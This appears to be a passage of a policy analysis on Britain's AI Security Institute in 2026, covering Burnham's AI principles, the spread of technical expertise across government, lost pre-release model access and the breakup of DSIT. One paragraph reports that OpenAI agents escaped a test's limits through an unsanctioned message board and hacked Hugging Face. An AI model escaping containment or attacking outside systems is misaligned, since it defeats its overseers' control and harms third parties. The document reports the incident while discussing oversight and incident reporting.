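Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks they know of and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Finally, AI should be a force for good and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it. Burnham told MPs that the independent experts might work inside the companies.

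The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists what is supposed to follow:

| Measure | The institute's announced part |
|---|---|
| A "Manchester Compact" on AI, for agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 | Publishes details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami |
| A request that companies be transparent and responsible | Offers them independent evaluation of their models |
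| Help for other countries | Shares its abilities and expertise |
| An AI cabinet committee, with Burnham as chair | None |
| An urgent investigation of the recent cyberattack on the DWP, and an expert-led review of its lessons | None |
| A rapid review of all departments' cyber defences | None |

The four-page letter can't have produced a cabinet committee and a plan for a treaty-like agreement by itself, since it arrived only the day before. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and in October Narayan had given the institute its role in standards. Burnham also spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the date on the letter. He told MPs that his position had come from those conversations, from the institute and from other leaders.

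But the institute had been advising the Prime Minister before it wrote. His office said he had talked to its staff over the preceding days. The institute also gave him a public assessment from people with no models to sell, which the companies could not. Its knowledge seems to have helped shape what he said, and probably how urgently he acted. Nobody outside can tell whether he would have announced anything different without it.

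### Whether the knowledge spread

The other departments also buy AI, build it into public services and defend themselves against attacks that use it, so they need some technical knowledge of their own.

The government's other main group of AI specialists, the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), began in November 2023, the same month as the institute. It builds AI tools for departments instead of testing frontier models for danger. According to *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT* (Trendall, 2024), i.AI started with 30 employees and had the equivalent of 43 full-time staff in early September 2024, out of an agreed 70. That is growth of little more than one person a month. The September figure is old and includes product managers and designers as well as AI engineers.

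In 2024 the government had two new teams of AI specialists, the institute and i.AI, each with a few dozen people. Departments outside the centre could work with i.AI on a tool, which is a good way to learn. But i.AI's work is not evidence that the institute spread its knowledge, because the two teams started separately and do different jobs.

Numbers alone make it hard to put experts in every department. Giving each of two dozen departments three people who can judge an AI supplier's claims would take 72 people, nearly three-quarters of the institute's technical staff if it has about 100. But class approvals now help a few other bodies hire specialists too.

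Knowledge can also spread through rules and tools, without anybody changing jobs. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute help set requirements for testing the AI that runs critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service could then certify companies to do the tests, and a department with no AI researchers could choose from a list of approved testers. They admit that widening the institute's role this way would need a political decision.

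The same paper warns against overstretching the technical staff, whom it calls the institute's "most critical asset", and specifically advises against making the institute responsible for the use of AI across the public sector. The risk of overstretching them is the main argument for keeping the knowledge concentrated. A hundred specialists working together can test a frontier model in days, but probably could not if they were scattered across Whitehall. The drawback is that a department may not know enough to realise when to ask them for help.

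Select committees have also worried about skills. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published twelve days before Burnham's evidence, MPs wrote that the government can't manage AI safety unless it assembles "the right skills to do the job". They wanted the country to keep and "constantly refresh" its frontier expertise, and to protect the institute's access to talent. But most of the ten gaps they identified concern missing rules or powers, such as a power to halt a release, and hardly any is mainly about a shortage of experts. The government lacked people who understood frontier AI in 2023, but by late 2026 these MPs were more concerned about what such people were allowed to do.

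The cyberattack on the DWP forced services offline in late November. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI, though investigators had not finished their work. The National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. The attack is poor evidence about the DWP's understanding of AI, because a department can understand the threat well and still depend on old or badly protected systems.

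Burnham's planned review of every department's defences could give outsiders their first systematic evidence of whether knowledge of AI-assisted attacks has spread, if the reviewers ask who in each department understands such attacks and publish the answer. The review will cover only defence, not whether a department can judge an AI product it wants to buy. Ministers also promised to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but the amendment only commits them to review whether the bill's rules should cover government services. The Budget's £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence, which probably includes the institute's extra money from October, is partly for schools, hospitals and councils.

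The evidence so far suggests that technical knowledge reached the top of government more than it spread across departments. It reached No 10, the security agencies and the officials in charge of AI policy, but the ability to test a frontier model is still mostly confined to the institute.

### What the institute cannot find out or do

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before their release, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company disagrees with a public assessment of its model's safety. Without guaranteed action, the institute's staff could get a model early, find a serious danger and brief the Prime Minister, and the company could still release the model.

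Access was the first of the three to fail. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request to hold back models in September came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which wanted to secure American systems before anyone shared the models with partners. An American official said this was "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get its usual chance to test them first.

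According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Trump administration reversed course in October and again allows American companies to give Britain early access to their AI models. The companies are not required to do so, and the administration could change its mind again.

Without early access, the institute can still test a publicly sold model on the day of release, but it loses time, and the company loses the chance to fix faults before the public finds them. If a company restricts a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, the institute may learn nothing about it. The institute can always test open models, which it found to be four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. If every company denied it access to closed models, the government's own knowledge could fall behind by roughly that much.

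Knowledge of incidents is another gap. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. In her House of Commons letter of 4 September, Chi Onwurah asked Narayan what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, whether voluntary commitments were still enough, and how confident the government was that developers tested their models properly. These questions concern the second test of literacy, and Parliament evidently did not know the answers.

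The institute's staff also learn little about how companies train their best models, though the institute disputes how little. This limits the November letter in particular. Researchers can measure a model's hacking ability by testing the finished model, but they need information from inside the companies to find out how much AI is speeding up AI research. Byrne reminded Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on its use of AI. If the institute sees less than such evaluators, its directors had good reason to call themselves highly uncertain.

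Secrecy limits what people outside a small group of recipients can learn from the institute. There is a good case for it, since a detailed account of how to get an anthrax recipe out of a chatbot would help people planning an attack. But when a minister relies on a private finding, MPs can't check whether the minister's account of it is accurate, and departments outside the group may not know the finding exists.

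In his October speech Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. He argued from this that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws. The inspectors could enter a mill without its owner's consent, and the institute has no comparable power. With frontier AI, unlike with the mills, Britain has acquired the experts before passing the laws.

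A legal right to test models would help in the ordinary case of a company that wants British customers but would prefer to skip the test, though it would have limits. The committee acknowledges that most developers of the most advanced models are based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model in the country, but a company could launch elsewhere first, and the condition would not apply to a model it never sold in Britain. If the US government forbade a company to share a model that Britain required it to share, the company would probably obey the US government. A regulator might also get more guarded answers than researchers who can't impose a fine.

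### The end of DSIT

Burnham's decision to disband DSIT in July 2026 worried people who thought the institute was working well. During an urgent question in the House of Lords, the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko said such a reorganisation would take 12 months, which he called "an eternity in AI", equal to three generations of frontier models (Computer Weekly, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*). He asked the government to make sure the institute and the Sovereign AI Unit kept up their momentum during this "unnecessary transition period".

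Ruth Anderson replied for the government that it was "incredibly important we keep up", and that this was why Britain would now have a dedicated AI minister attending cabinet. Her answer addressed the importance of AI more than the lost year. A minister who attends cabinet can protect the institute's budget and get its findings heard, but can't do much to speed up the transfer of contracts, computer systems and approvals between departments.

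Slightly more than one generation of models has come out since then, by Tarassenko's reckoning. The institute has resumed testing models before release, started work on international standards and briefed the Prime Minister. But it was slow to answer MPs in the summer and had no open technical vacancies in late November, which would fit a difficult move. The cause is hard to identify because the institute's leaders changed and the White House intervened during the same few months.

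The move also separated the institute from other technical teams. In 2024 the Labour government moved i.AI, the Government Digital Service and the Central Digital and Data Office into DSIT, which already housed the institute, to create a "digital centre of government". Two years later the Government Digital Service went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and the Sovereign AI Unit went to the new business and science department. The institute is now closer to the Prime Minister, but its staff have to work across departments with the people who run the government's digital services.
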